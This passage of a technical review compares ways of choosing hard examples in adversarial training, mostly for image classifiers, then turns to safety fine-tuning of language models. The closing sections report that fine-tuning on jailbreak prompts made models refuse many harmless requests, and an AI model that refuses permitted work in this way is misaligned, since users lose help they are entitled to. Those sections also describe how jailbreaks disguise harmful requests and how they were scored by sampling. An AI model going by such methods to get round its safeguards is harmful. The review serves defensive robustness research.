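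The benefit, however, probably comes from the stronger attacks on easy images, the mild early phase, or both, rather than from gentler treatment of hard images. A second version of the method measures how far the other classes' probabilities are from the correct class's. This measure is never negative, so no image gets a limit below 8/255, and even a confidently misclassified image gets about 9.7/255. This version did equally well, with 50.01% on ResNet-18 and 54.08% on the larger network. A run with the same early phase and one larger limit for all images would separate the two possible causes.

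### Examples that serve accuracy and examples that serve robustness

Ge, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training*, offer a reason to press harder on easy images. They score each image by a running average of the probability that the network gives the correct class under attack:

$$c^{t} = a\,c^{t-1} + (1-a)\,p_y(x+\delta)$$

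where t is the epoch and a sets how slowly the average changes. They call the images with the lowest scores accuracy-crucial and those with the highest robustness-crucial. In the terms used so far, these are the hard and the easy images.

To test the division, they trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, which penalizes changes in the model's predictions under attack, normally with a weight of 6. After epoch 50, they changed that weight for only the hardest or only the easiest 30% of images. Lowering it on the hard images raised clean accuracy more and reduced robustness less than lowering it on the easy ones. Raising it on the easy images added more robustness and reduced clean accuracy less than raising it on the hard ones. They also tried giving the hard images a larger ordinary loss, which raised clean accuracy but made robust overfitting severe.

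The pruning experiment by Lee and colleagues supports the division under a strong attack. Robust accuracy fell when they removed the easiest 10,000 images and rose when they removed the hardest. Clean accuracy, by contrast, hardly changed without the easiest images (87.27% against 87.19%) but fell to 84.70% without the hardest.

Ge and colleagues turn the finding into a rule by ranking all M training images from the lowest score to the highest and raising the penalty weight evenly along the ranking:

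$$\lambda_i = \lambda_{\min} + \frac{\lambda_{\max}-\lambda_{\min}}{M-1}\,\big(\mathrm{rank}(c_i)-1\big)$$

If the penalty weight ranges from 1 to 15, the hardest image gets a weight of 1, the middle one 8 and the easiest 15. MART, the misclassification-aware loss, does the reverse and gives harder images more weight. For ordinary multi-step training, Ge and colleagues show the improvement only under twenty-step PGD, which is weak evidence because GAIRAT's gains under PGD did not hold under stronger attacks.

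They did use AutoAttack to evaluate single-step training, where the rule sets the size of the attack step instead of the penalty. Added to GradAlign, a method that stabilises such training, the rule raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 38.41% to 40.58% and clean accuracy from 75.96% to 76.50%. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy rose by only 0.35 points. Added to a plainer single-step method, the rule prevented catastrophic overfitting for all 100 epochs and raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 76.13% to 89.22%, but lowered robust accuracy from 38.94% to 37.27%.

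### Softer labels for hard examples

Lee and colleagues compare a graded method directly with a cut-off. They found that the best share of hard images to prune varies with the attack limit, so a good threshold is hard to choose in advance. Their graded method, difficulty-proportional label smoothing (DPLS), keeps every image under full attack and smooths each label in proportion to the image's difficulty.

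An ordinary label asks the network to give the correct class a probability of 1. DPLS asks for less on harder images:

$$t_y(x) = 1-(1-\lambda)\,s(x), \qquad t_j(x) = \frac{(1-\lambda)\,s(x)}{C-1} \quad (j\neq y)$$

C is the number of classes. The difficulty s(x) is the share of the first 90 epochs in which the network misclassified the unaltered image, rescaled to run from 0 for the easiest image to 1 for the hardest. The constant λ is the target probability of the correct class for the hardest image. If λ were 0.7 on CIFAR-10, the hardest image would have a target of 0.7 for its own class and 0.033 for each of the others. An image with a difficulty of 0.5 would have a target of 0.85 for its own class, and the easiest image would keep its ordinary label.

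With such a label, the gradient on the correct logit is p_y − t_y instead of p_y − 1. If the target t_y is 0.7, the gradient reaches zero once the network gives the correct class of the attacked image a probability of 0.7, whereas with an ordinary label its magnitude would still be 0.3. The network can therefore learn from a hard image without being trained to become certain of it, which discourages memorising. Lee and colleagues prove that, in their linear model, the best target is proportional to the strength of the image's robust feature.

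They trained WideResNet-28-10 at 8/255 for 90 epochs, then continued in one of four ways: unchanged, without the hardest 10% of images, with DPLS, or with every image smoothed by the average amount DPLS uses. Each cell shows clean accuracy and robust accuracy under adaptive auto attack. STL-10 is another set of photographs in ten classes.

| Dataset and base loss | Full training | Hardest 10% pruned | Uniform smoothing | DPLS |
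|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 87.19% / 51.80% | 86.44% / 52.56% | 86.96% / 51.99% | 87.13% / 54.03% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 85.66% / 54.08% | 84.07% / 54.64% | 86.32% / 54.02% | 85.36% / 55.19% |
| CIFAR-100, standard | 62.88% / 27.36% | 62.28% / 28.05% | 63.02% / 27.67% | 62.95% / 29.33% |
| SVHN, standard | 92.96% / 35.20% | 92.68% / 40.87% | 92.65% / 38.44% | 92.94% / 42.01% |
| STL-10, standard | 66.95% / 33.12% | 66.75% / 33.15% | 66.90% / 32.05% | 66.16% / 34.75% |

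DPLS has the highest robust accuracy in every row, 0.6 to 1.6 points above pruning. It also has higher clean accuracy than pruning in every row except the last. Uniform smoothing helped little or not at all except on SVHN, so it matters which images get the softer labels. At a limit of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, pruning lowered robust accuracy from 83.04% to 82.70%, while DPLS raised it to 84.51%.

The SVHN gain needs more caution than the others. It is 24 points under PGD, from 52.88% to 76.53%, but only 7 under the stronger attack, so soft labels can make PGD overstate robustness, just as weights can. The baseline is also poor, since Fakorede and colleagues' much smaller ResNet-18 reached 45.94% under AutoAttack. With TRADES, the SVHN baseline is 47.46%, and DPLS added only 1.6 points.

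General remedies for robust overfitting perform nearly as well as DPLS without ranking any images. In a separate 200-epoch comparison on CIFAR-10 by Lee and colleagues, a method that combined the predictions of other trained networks with averaging of the model's weights over time reached 53.49% robust accuracy, against 53.98% for DPLS. Adding DPLS to adversarial weight perturbation raised robust accuracy by about half a point. DPLS still needs tuning, because Lee and colleagues chose λ separately for each dataset and base loss.

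A graded method can keep the robustness to strong attacks that pruning gains and avoid most of pruning's loss of clean accuracy. Grading alone doesn't guarantee this. GAIRAT and the margin weights on the standard loss are also graded, but under AutoAttack both did worse than full training. They take most of the training signal away from easy images, whereas DPLS leaves those images at full strength and the margin-based limits allow stronger attacks on them.

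## How the threshold changes clean accuracy

In the comparison with softer labels, pruning the hardest images lowered clean accuracy in every test, but attacking fewer images can also raise it. Whether clean accuracy rises or falls depends mainly on what the trainer does with the unselected images.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Less is More*, tried two methods on a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10. In one run, they trained on 30% of the images at a time and attacked all of them. They reselected the images every 20 epochs so that a network trained on them would do well on attacked held-out images, which favors representative images rather than hard ones. In another run, they used BulletTrain, by Hua and colleagues, which trains on every image but attacks the easy ones weakly and doesn't attack the misclassified ones.

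Plain TRADES gave 82.73% clean accuracy. Leaving out 70% of the images lowered it to 77.62%, while BulletTrain raised it to 84.60%. When Li and colleagues applied BulletTrain to the 30% subset, they got 79.21%, so easing the attack recovered part of the accuracy lost by leaving out images.

The table lists the main cases. Each row has its own network, schedule and attack, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

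| Unselected images | Selection | Clean accuracy (full training / selection) | Change in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in, unaltered | Hardest 10% attacked, Losch and colleagues | 89.2% / 91.9% | −16.9 points |
| Stay in, unaltered | Hardest 50% attacked, Losch and colleagues | 89.2% / 89.4% | −2.7 |
| Stay in, unaltered | Random 20% of each batch attacked, Asante and colleagues | 73.87% / 71.44% | −4.1 |
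| Left out | Easiest 20% removed, Lee and colleagues | 87.19% / 87.27% | −2.1 |
| Left out | Hardest 20% removed, Lee and colleagues | 87.19% / 84.70% | +1.6 |
| Left out | Representative 30% kept, Li and colleagues | 82.73% / 77.62% | −7.5 |
| Left out | Highest-loss 20% kept, Asante and colleagues | 73.87% / 44.66% | −6.6 |

### When the unselected images stay in training

Training on unaltered images lets the network keep using faint patterns, so clean accuracy should rise when the trainer attacks fewer images. Losch and colleagues found this on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and their 200-class version of ImageNet, where clean accuracy was higher than with full adversarial training whenever they attacked less than half the data. Their exact CIFAR-10 figures for attacking the hardest images first are below.

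| Hardest images attacked, out of 50,000 | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy with TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 91.9% | 87.0% |
| 10,000 | 91.2% | 87.4% |
| 15,000 | 90.5% | 84.2% |
| 20,000 | 89.7% | 85.6% |
| 25,000 | 89.4% | 84.3% |
| 50,000 (full adversarial training) | 89.2% | 88.6% |

Without TRADES, nearly all the gain in clean accuracy comes from attacking fewer than 20,000 images, and the accompanying loss of robust accuracy grows as that number falls. Going from 20,000 attacked images to 15,000 adds 0.8 points of clean accuracy and loses 1.6 points of robust accuracy. Going from 10,000 to 5,000 adds 0.7 points and loses 7.0. Going from 50,000 to 25,000 saves compute but hardly changes clean accuracy.

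TRADES reverses the effect because Losch and colleagues used a heavier penalty for smaller selections, with a weight of 12 at 5,000 images and 6 at 45,000 or more. With 5,000 images attacked, TRADES reached 87.0% clean and 57.2% robust accuracy, while the plain loss with 10,000 attacked did better on both, at 91.2% and 59.1%. Attacking more images, when that is possible, therefore works better than raising the penalty. The TRADES column also varies by two or three points between neighbouring rows, so small differences in it mean little.

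Clean accuracy also depends on which images the trainer attacks. Attacking the easiest images first gave higher clean accuracy than attacking the hardest first, but much lower robust accuracy. This is probably because the faint patterns matter most for hard images, which fits Ge and colleagues' division into accuracy-crucial and robustness-crucial images. A poor selection can reduce both clean and robust accuracy. Attacking only the 5,000 cats gave much lower robust accuracy than attacking the 5,000 hardest images, and 0.9 points lower clean accuracy (91.0%).

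### The weight on the clean loss

Asante and colleagues also kept the unselected images in training, except when they reran informed data selection, the loss-based method of Mendonça and colleagues. In Asante and colleagues' results, attacking fewer images did not produce a similar gain in clean accuracy. Each table cell gives the result at a selection fraction of 30%, followed by the result at 20%.

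| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 83.46% | 58.46% | 44.53% |
| Full adversarial training | 73.87% | 43.54% | 37.18% |
| Random selection | 72.76% / 71.44% | 42.10% / 42.31% | 30.82% / 28.97% |
| Margin selection | 73.84% / 73.56% | 42.29% / 41.97% | 31.68% / 31.18% |
| Local stability | 76.75% / 74.40% | 49.24% / 47.56% | 40.66% / 38.68% |
| Informed data selection | 71.69% / 44.66% | 45.45% / 39.39% | 33.27% / 26.33% |

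Only local-stability selection had higher clean accuracy than full adversarial training on all three datasets. Lowering the threshold from 30% to 20% reduced clean accuracy in every case but one. Random selection gave the strangest result, because it mixes attacked and unaltered images yet had lower clean accuracy than both full adversarial training and ordinary training. Ye and colleagues found the same on CIFAR-10 with a quarter of each batch attacked. Random selection had 71.28% clean accuracy, compared with 78.73% for full adversarial training and 89.27% for ordinary training. Margin selection reached 79.32% and gradient matching 73.48%.

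The weight on the clean loss may explain this. Asante and colleagues multiply the loss on each unaltered image by a constant λ. If the trainer attacks a fraction ρ of the batch, the attacked images' share of the total weight is

$$\frac{\rho}{\rho + \lambda(1-\rho)}$$

With ρ at 20%, the share is 20% if λ is 1, 50% if λ is 0.25, and 100% if λ is 0. Setting λ to 0 is the same as leaving out the unaltered images. A small λ would therefore turn random selection into adversarial training on a fifth of the data per epoch. In runs as short as these, that would lower clean accuracy, and attacking 20% would do worse than attacking 30%. Neither group states its λ, so this is a guess.

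The same constant works differently in the loss that Ye and colleagues use. Their loss averages the attacked loss over the selected images alone, so the attacked part always has a share of 1/(1 + λ). Changing the selection fraction changes how many images that part is averaged over, but not its share. Two papers can therefore both report results for "25% attacked" even though their losses give very different weight to the attacked images.

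On CIFAR-100, Losch and colleagues attacked images from 10 of the 100 classes and weighted them up to 18 times as heavily as the others. This raised robust accuracy on the attacked classes but left both clean and robust accuracy low on the rest. When they reused the network on another dataset, where heavy weights had improved robust accuracy, clean accuracy also rose, although one usually falls as the other rises.

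### When the trainer leaves images out

Removing images from training doesn't add any unaltered ones, so any change in clean accuracy comes from the missing data. Lee and colleagues measured this change by removing 0 to 35% of CIFAR-10, starting with either the hardest or the easiest images. As in their other removal tests, they removed the images only for the last 20 of 110 epochs.

As they removed more of the hardest images, clean accuracy fell, while robust accuracy rose until about 20% were gone and then declined. Judging from the exact figures for two points, the tradeoff seems to worsen as they removed more. Removing the first 10% lowered clean accuracy by 0.75 points and raised robust accuracy by 0.76 points. Removing the next 10% lowered clean accuracy by another 1.74 points and raised robust accuracy by another 0.80. Removing the easiest images had no real benefit on either measure.

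The best point moves with the attack limit. The table gives the effect of removing the hardest 10%, in percentage points.

| Attack limit | Standard loss (clean / robust) | TRADES (clean / robust) |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | −0.75 / +0.76 | −1.59 / +0.56 |
| 4/255 | −0.54 / +0.68 | −1.24 / −0.18 |
| 2/255 | −1.22 / −0.34 | −1.24 / −0.60 |

Clean accuracy fell in all six comparisons, while the gain in robust accuracy shrank and became a loss. A sweep like Lee and colleagues' finds the best threshold for a single dataset and attack limit, so "intractable", their word for the search, is too strong in that case. But a threshold found at 8/255 clearly can't be carried over to 2/255.

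Hard images help clean accuracy only if their labels are correct. When Lee and colleagues removed the 5,000 hardest images from the start, clean accuracy in the final version fell from 86.82% to 85.99%. When they kept the images but gave them random labels, it fell to 82.31%.

Their linear model offers an explanation, because its memorised feature still helps on new hard images that nobody has attacked. With m normal and n hard training images, adding hard ones raises overall clean accuracy if

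$$n^3 \le \beta\,m^3$$

where β is the strength of the non-robust features relative to the robust one. If β is 0.5, hard images can make up 44% of the training set before adding more does harm. The derivation is approximate, and the approximation requires the classifier's bias to be small compared with n/m. It is therefore least reliable for training sets with very few hard images.

With much more data, dropping easy images can raise clean accuracy. *PUMA* reports tests on CIFAR-10 with a million generated images added. Clean accuracy was 87.87% without pruning, 88.87% without the easiest 22% of images and 86.05% without the hardest 12%. Removing a random 22% gave 87.64%, so the gain came from removing easy images in particular. Removing the easy images also lowered robust accuracy by 1.2 points. Removing the hard images no longer improved robust accuracy, which fell from 58.57% to 58.40%.

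*PUMA* uses a small linear problem with a known true boundary to explain why dropping easy images lowers clean accuracy. An attack can push an image very close to the boundary into the other class, where its label is wrong. Removing easy images increases the share of these mislabelled images. In the linear problem, also removing the images nearest the boundary solved this. That did not work well on real photographs, so the final method removes the easiest images and weakens the attack on those nearest the boundary. It reached 91.37% clean accuracy, a gain of 3.5 points, with almost unchanged robust accuracy (58.53%). However, the robust scores come from a single type of attack.

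Some of the clean accuracy lost in hard-only or subset training may reflect less training, though doubling the epochs closed little of the gap in the runs by Li and colleagues. Their 100 epochs on 30% of the data amount to 30 passes through the full set. Doubling the epochs raised clean accuracy from 77.62% to 78.76% with one selection method and from 75.61% to 75.75% with another, while training on all the data for 200 epochs reached 83.32%.

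### Informed data selection

Mendonça and colleagues use one ranking to choose both which images to train on and whether to use them attacked or unaltered. They attack every image in the batch, rank the attacked and unaltered copies together by loss, highest first, and update the weights using only the top share P of the list.

Suppose four images have losses of 0.05, 0.2, 0.9 and 2.5 before an attack, and 0.3, 1.4, 2.2 and 4.0 after it. When P is 0.5, the update uses the copies with losses of 4.0, 2.5, 2.2 and 1.4, and three of these are attacked copies. When P is 0.25, it uses only the two copies of the hardest image.

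Mendonça and colleagues varied the share of copies used for training on CIFAR-10 from 0.2 to 1.0. Using half the copies gave slightly higher clean accuracy than using all of them, and robust accuracy was about the same for any share from 0.5 up. Smaller shares brought no gain, and the researchers suggest that training with them would require more epochs or more samples. They tested the last epoch with PGD, so reduced overfitting could explain a small lead.

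They also propose setting the share automatically from the accuracy λ_acc in the previous epoch:

$$P^{(t)} = \big(1-\lambda_{acc}^{(t-1)}\big)\,P^{(t-1)}, \qquad P^{(0)}=1$$

As printed, this formula shrinks the share almost to zero. If accuracy is 40%, 50% and 60% in the first three epochs, the share falls to 0.6, then 0.3, then 0.12. But the paper's graph of the share over 200 epochs covers only 0.6 to 1.0. The run times also suggest a high share, since the automatic version took 20,161 seconds, almost as long as training on all examples (20,200 seconds). The code probably used a different rule, so anyone who implements the printed formula should expect different results.

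The printed score has a similar problem. It adds up, over all C classes, the logarithm of the summed exponentials minus the label's entry for that class. Because the label has a single 1 and otherwise zeros, the total is

$$E = C\,\log\sum_k e^{f_k} - 1$$

This formula doesn't depend on which class is correct, and its value is largest for images with large logits, which are often the confident ones. It may just be a misprint for cross-entropy. But Mendonça and colleagues report that attacked copies outnumbered unaltered ones at first and that this changed after a few epochs. A ranking by true loss should seldom select more unaltered copies than attacked ones, because PGD raises an image's loss and so ranks the attacked copy higher.

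In Asante and colleagues' rerun, which they describe as ranking examples by cross-entropy, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 71.69% to 44.66% when the share dropped from 30% to 20%. The 44.66% is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so one failed run can't explain it. Robust accuracy fell much less, from 32.21% to 29.52%, so most of the images the network stopped classifying correctly were ones it had got right only without an attack.

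The missing easy images are a likelier cause than the lack of unaltered copies, which can't be the whole cause because full adversarial training uses none and still had 73.87% clean accuracy. At 20%, the update uses only the worst mistakes, many of them ambiguous, and an easy image gets no training until its loss is among the highest in the batch. Lee and colleagues' network trained on only the 10,000 hardest images is an extreme case of the same problem, with 19.92% clean accuracy. Clean accuracy also fell on the other datasets, but only by 1 to 7 points. The drop on CIFAR-10 could be due to a tipping point between 20% and 30%, or just to a badly tuned short run. Nobody has published a run between those two thresholds.

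### Choosing a threshold

*Efficient Adversarial Training With Data Pruning* (2022) found that the best share of training examples to prune differs from case to case. In its experiments, pruning by loss beat random pruning on MNIST but did worse on CIFAR-10. A trainer therefore has to find the threshold by experiment rather than copy a published fraction. The following procedure avoids the main errors in the studies above.

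1. **Decide what happens to the unselected images**, and fix the loss weights. Changing them during the sweep would mix their effect with that of the threshold.
2. **Hold out part of the training data.** Use it to choose both the threshold and the stopping point, and keep the test set for the end.
3. **Train at several selection fractions**, for example 10%, 20%, 30%, 50% and 70%, and include full adversarial training. Every run needs the complete learning-rate schedule.
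4. **Add a random-selection control at each fraction**, with the same number of images and the same weights.
5. **Record clean and robust accuracy for the same saved version of the network**, using AutoAttack or an attack of similar strength. For a language model, the counterpart of clean accuracy includes how often it refuses harmless requests.
6. **Repeat the promising runs** with different random seeds, since many of the differences above are smaller than a point.
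7. **Apply a rule chosen in advance**, then test the winner once on the test set.

The rule matters because different aims lead to different thresholds. In the CIFAR-10 results of Losch and colleagues, a trainer who wants to attack as few images as possible while staying within three points of full training's robust accuracy should choose 25,000. One who insists on at least 90% clean accuracy should choose 15,000, which lowers robust accuracy by 5.7 points. Trainers should also check whether full training with a smaller TRADES penalty gives the same clean accuracy with a smaller loss of robustness. Selective training improves the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy only if it beats that simpler adjustment, though it may still save compute.

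With a fixed score threshold, the number of selected images also needs checking, because it changes during training. Li and colleagues tracked training over 200 epochs with a five-step attack. The images that the network classified correctly even under attack steadily increased and came to dominate, while misclassified and boundary images decreased. A threshold that selects 60% of the images at epoch 10 might select only 20% at epoch 150. If the unselected images stay in training unaltered, training drifts towards ordinary training, which favours clean accuracy over robustness.

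The trainer should therefore log how many images are selected in each epoch and give the random control the same number. A control fixed at the average of 40% would attack too few images early and too many late. Margins on unaltered images can stay high while robustness declines, in which case the threshold would fail to reselect the vulnerable images. If robust accuracy on the held-out data starts to fall as the count shrinks, a simple remedy is to set a minimum selection fraction.

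## Retraining an existing model on the inputs it fails

A developer with a finished model can collect the inputs it handles badly and train it a little further on those. This is called retraining, or fine-tuning when it changes the model only slightly. Training on these hard examples alone risks making the model fail on easy ones, which seem safe to leave out because it already handles them.

In adversarial training, the program attacks the current model at every update, so the adversarial examples change as the model does. A developer who retrains an existing model usually collects its failures once and reuses them, so they won't cover any new weaknesses in the retrained model. Retraining also starts with a model that can already classify most ordinary images and may lose that ability, whereas a network trained from scratch on only the hardest images never learns to do so.

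### Forgetting

A network uses the same weights for every input, so an update that corrects one mistake also changes the outputs for other inputs. In ordinary training, those inputs appear again in the next epoch, and training on them moves their outputs back. In retraining, they may never appear again, so the network can gradually lose behaviour that the new data doesn't cover, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

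In a control experiment in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned two language models on harmless prompts, using each model's own answers as the training targets. The share of plainly harmful requests that received harmful answers rose from 1.1% to 6.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 8.0% to 10.6% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. After training on twice as many harmless prompts, the rates were 8.1% for the 8B model and 16.6% for the 3B model. The training data neither encouraged harmful answers nor reinforced refusing harmful requests.

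Developers usually remedy this by mixing in examples of the behaviour they want to keep, so they have to choose those examples as well as the failures to correct.

### Ranking adversarial images for retraining

Durán and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding the retraining of convolutional neural networks against adversarial inputs*, compared six ways of ranking images for retraining. Two of them measure uncertainty. One is predictive entropy, and the other, DeepGini, is

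$$G(x) = 1 - \sum_k p_k(x)^2$$

With two classes, DeepGini is 0.5 when the probabilities are equal and 0.04 when they are 0.98 and 0.02. Two "surprise" scores measure how much the network's activations for an image differ from its activations for the training images. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that an image activates. The sixth ranking is random, as a control.

The team used five datasets and small networks of four to nine layers. They made adversarial images from part of the training data with three attacks, then retrained in three ways:

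- from scratch, on original and adversarial images
- from the old weights, on original and adversarial images
- from the old weights, on adversarial images only

For each ranking, they retrained 20 times from the same starting weights, each time on a different number of top-ranked images, and reported the best result. The table compares random order with ranking by entropy for the two methods that keep the old weights. Accuracy is measured on a test set of half unaltered and half attacked images.

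| Dataset | Before retraining | Original and adversarial images (random / entropy) | Adversarial images only (random / entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 84.8% | 94.0% / 96.1% | 95.7% / 96.0% |
| Intel scenes | 68.7% | 73.8% / 74.0% | 71.8% / 72.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.7% | 64.1% / 64.3% | 65.3% / 63.6% |
| MNIST | 97.7% | 98.7% / 99.1% | 98.8% / 99.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 83.4% | 89.2% / 90.9% | 90.6% / 90.7% |

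Durán and colleagues recommend the uncertainty scores, which came first, or within 0.1 points of first, in 11 of the 15 combinations of dataset and method. But these scores had only a small lead over random order. Entropy and random order were within half a point of each other in 12 of the 15 combinations, and random order was 1.7 points better on CIFAR-10 with adversarial images only. Each figure is the best of 20 runs, chosen on the test images, so gaps this small may be due to chance.

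The stronger argument for entropy is that it sometimes needed fewer images. When models were retrained from their old weights on both kinds of image, entropy order reached its best MNIST result with 14,000 of the 55,998 images, while random order needed all of them. On traffic signs, entropy order needed 12,250 images and random order 29,750. On CIFAR-10 the difference was slight, with 26,400 images for entropy order and 28,800 for random. Each of these numbers marks the peak of an uneven curve, so another run might give different ones. Ranking by entropy also doesn't reduce the work of making adversarial images, because it scores images that the attacks have already altered. Entropy took under a minute to compute for a whole dataset, while neuron coverage took between one and seven hours and was among the worst rankings.

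This experiment is weak evidence about robust accuracy. A strong attack reduces an undefended network's accuracy to nearly 0%, which would put the average over the two halves at 50% or less. All five networks started above 50%, and the MNIST network started at 97.7%, so the attacks must have failed on many images. The team also made the attacked test images before retraining and did not attack the retrained networks again.

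Averaging over both halves can also hide forgetting. Suppose a network scores 90% on unaltered images and 50% on attacked ones, an average of 70%. If retraining changes these scores to 80% and 66%, the average rises to 73% even though accuracy on unaltered images has fallen by 10 points. Leaving out the original images lowered the scores in the table only a little, except for a 2-point drop on the Intel scenes, but we would need separate scores for the two halves to tell whether the networks forgot anything.

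### Boundary images for a robot arm

Jia, Poskitt and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting adversarial training in safety-critical systems through boundary data selection*, wanted to reduce the cost of protecting robots that work next to people. Their method, RAST-AT, makes a one-step FGSM attack on each image and selects the image if the attack changes the model's answer:

$$f(x_{\text{adv}}) \neq f(x)$$

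The model then trains on both the image and its attacked version. A larger attack changes more of the model's answers, so it selects more images. The selected images are near the decision boundary, whether or not the model classifies them correctly. Selection uses the model's own answers instead of true labels, so people have to label only the selected images.

In a first test, a network was trained on a random fifth of the data and then updated with the selected images. On CIFAR-10, selecting about a third of the images took 69% less time than using all of them, but test accuracy was 4 percentage points lower. On MNIST, selecting 4% of the images gave a test accuracy within 1 percentage point of that from using all of them.

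Jia and colleagues also compared RAST-AT with two other rules for finding boundary images. One selects images whose two highest class probabilities are close, and the other selects images on which the model is most uncertain after a small uniform change. When each rule picked about 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, the two other rules had 1,757 in common, but RAST-AT shared only 712 with the first and 676 with the second. An image can therefore be easy to attack without the model being unsure of it. RAST-AT gave higher accuracy than both, by up to 10 points when selecting 10% of the data. They didn't compare it with random selection, however, so the result doesn't show that boundary images are better than an arbitrary set of the same size.

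They then compared adversarial training on selected images with two versions that use every image. The number of images includes attacked copies.

| Method on CIFAR-10 | Images | Time | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on FGSM images | Accuracy on PGD images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-step attack, all images | 100,000 | 149 s | 83% | 59% | 56% |
| One-step attack, all images | 100,000 | 86 s | 79% | 72% | 74% |
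| One-step attack, selected images | 81,923 | 69 s | 79% | 72% | 75% |

Selection left out 18% of the images and reduced the time by 21%, with the same accuracy. But the last two columns don't show robust accuracy in the usual sense, probably because the team made the attacked test images against the original network and reused them on the updated ones. An updated network can learn to resist those images and still be easy to attack directly. The results suggest this reuse because both networks trained with FGSM did better on the PGD images than on the FGSM images, although eight-step PGD should fool a network more often than one-step FGSM.

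The last test used a real robot arm that takes cards from a person's hand. An adversarial patch, a printed pattern stuck on the card, can fool the arm's object detector. The team made 20 attacks meant to stop the arm from gripping the card and 20 meant to make it hit the person's hand. They then retrained the detector on 322 images selected from 592 and repeated the attacks.

| Aim of the attack | Successes before retraining | Successes after |
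|---|---|---|
| Make the arm miss the card | 19 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Make the arm hit the hand | 13 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

The first improvement is too large to be chance, but the fall from 13 to 9 successful attacks in 20 trials could easily be chance. Jia and colleagues describe this as defending against 60% and 20% of attacks, which are the percentage-point drops in the success rates. They don't report designing a new patch against the retrained detector, as a real attacker might. They also didn't retrain a detector on all 592 images or on a random 322, so the trial shows that retraining helped, but not whether selecting the images did.

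### Fine-tuning with less weight on hard images

In contrast, Liu and colleagues gave hard images less weight in their 2021 preprint. They started with a network that had already been through adversarial training and fine-tuned it on additional images. The fine-tuning continued adversarial training, with new attacks on the current network for every batch, but it used a low learning rate, as most retraining does, and so risked robust overfitting. Ordinary adversarial fine-tuning began to do worse after five epochs.

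Their weight for each image is the probability p that the network gives the correct class under attack, rescaled within the batch. The cross-entropy gradient on the correct logit has size 1 − p, so the weighted gradient is proportional to

$$p\,(1-p)$$

The weight is 0.09 for an image with p at 0.1 or 0.9, and it reaches its maximum of 0.25 when p is 0.5. Images with intermediate values of p therefore have the most influence, while the worst mistakes have as little as the confident successes.

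The preprint reports that its method reaches 56.99% robust accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 55.49% for ordinary adversarial fine-tuning. But the method also includes a penalty like the one in TRADES. The 2024 journal version by Liu and colleagues separates the penalty from the rest of the method.

| Fine-tuning method | CIFAR-10, 1 epoch | CIFAR-10, 5 epochs | SVHN, 1 epoch | SVHN, 5 epochs |
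|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial fine-tuning | 54.11% | 55.49% | 70.81% | 72.18% |
| Weights only | 54.69% | 56.41% | 70.83% | 72.72% |
| Penalty only | 54.73% | 56.55% | 72.29% | 73.17% |
| Both | 54.69% | 56.99% | 72.53% | 73.35% |

Without any fine-tuning, the networks scored 52.01% on CIFAR-10 and 67.77% on SVHN. Most of the improvement therefore came from the extra data. Lowering the weights of hard images added at most 0.9 points on its own, and almost nothing after one epoch on SVHN. The penalty did slightly better in every column. Still, lowering the weights never did worse than ordinary fine-tuning, which is some evidence against concentrating on the worst failures. The results don't include accuracy on unaltered images, so they don't show whether fine-tuning reduced it.

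### Scoring a prompt by the model's own answers

For a language model, the counterpart of an adversarial image is a jailbreak prompt, which wraps a harmful request in a role-play, a hypothetical story or some other disguise so that the model answers instead of refusing. Gupta and colleagues score each prompt by how often it works. They sample 64 answers from the model, and three safety classifiers vote on whether each is harmful. The prompt's harmful rate is

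$$h(p) = \frac{\text{number of answers judged harmful}}{64}$$

A prompt that produces six harmful answers has a rate of 0.094. A language model can refuse a prompt once and comply the next time, so sampling only one answer would miss many weaknesses.

They scored 5,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection of jailbreaks. The 8B model never gave a harmful answer to 2,607 of them, always did so for 5, and sometimes did for the other 2,388. The 3B model's counts were 2,504, 8 and 2,488. Only the prompts that sometimes got a harmful answer were eligible for training, because the training target is one of the model's own safe answers, and a prompt that always gets a harmful answer doesn't provide one. Training on images doesn't have this limitation, since the correct label is available however badly the model does. The need for a safe answer excluded few prompts here, but it could exclude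 many of the most important ones for a model with weaker safety training.

The scoring takes much more work than the training. Selecting roughly 1,200 prompts required 320,000 answers from each model and 960,000 judgements from the classifiers.

### Training on the hardest prompts

Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the hardest half of its eligible prompts. For comparison, they trained other copies on a random half of the same prompts and on an equal number of harmless ones. Each prompt had the same training answer in every run, so the hard and random runs differed only in the prompts and their order. They used LoRA, a common method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones.

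They also tested a remedy for excessive refusal. In the mixed runs, they alternated jailbreak prompts with look-alikes, which are harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. They paired each look-alike with an answer in which the model had complied. The table shows the share of WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded and the shares of harmless prompts that the model refused. The look-alike column has one figure for each of two test sets.

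| Model and training | Attack success | Refusal of look-alikes | Refusal of plain harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before fine-tuning | 11.5% | 22.4% / 20.2% | 4.5% |
| 8B, harmless prompts only | 12.8% | 32.4% / 28.4% | 4.7% |
| 8B, hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% / 80.4% | 32.0% |
| 8B, random half | 3.1% | 78.6% / 74.3% | 35.7% |
| 8B, hardest half, mixed | 5.1% | 49.0% / 51.2% | 14.3% |
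| 8B, random half, mixed | 7.9% | 30.0% / 39.8% | 16.7% |
| 3B, before fine-tuning | 20.1% | 14.3% / 21.8% | 5.1% |
| 3B, harmless prompts only | 11.8% | 17.6% / 28.1% | 4.1% |
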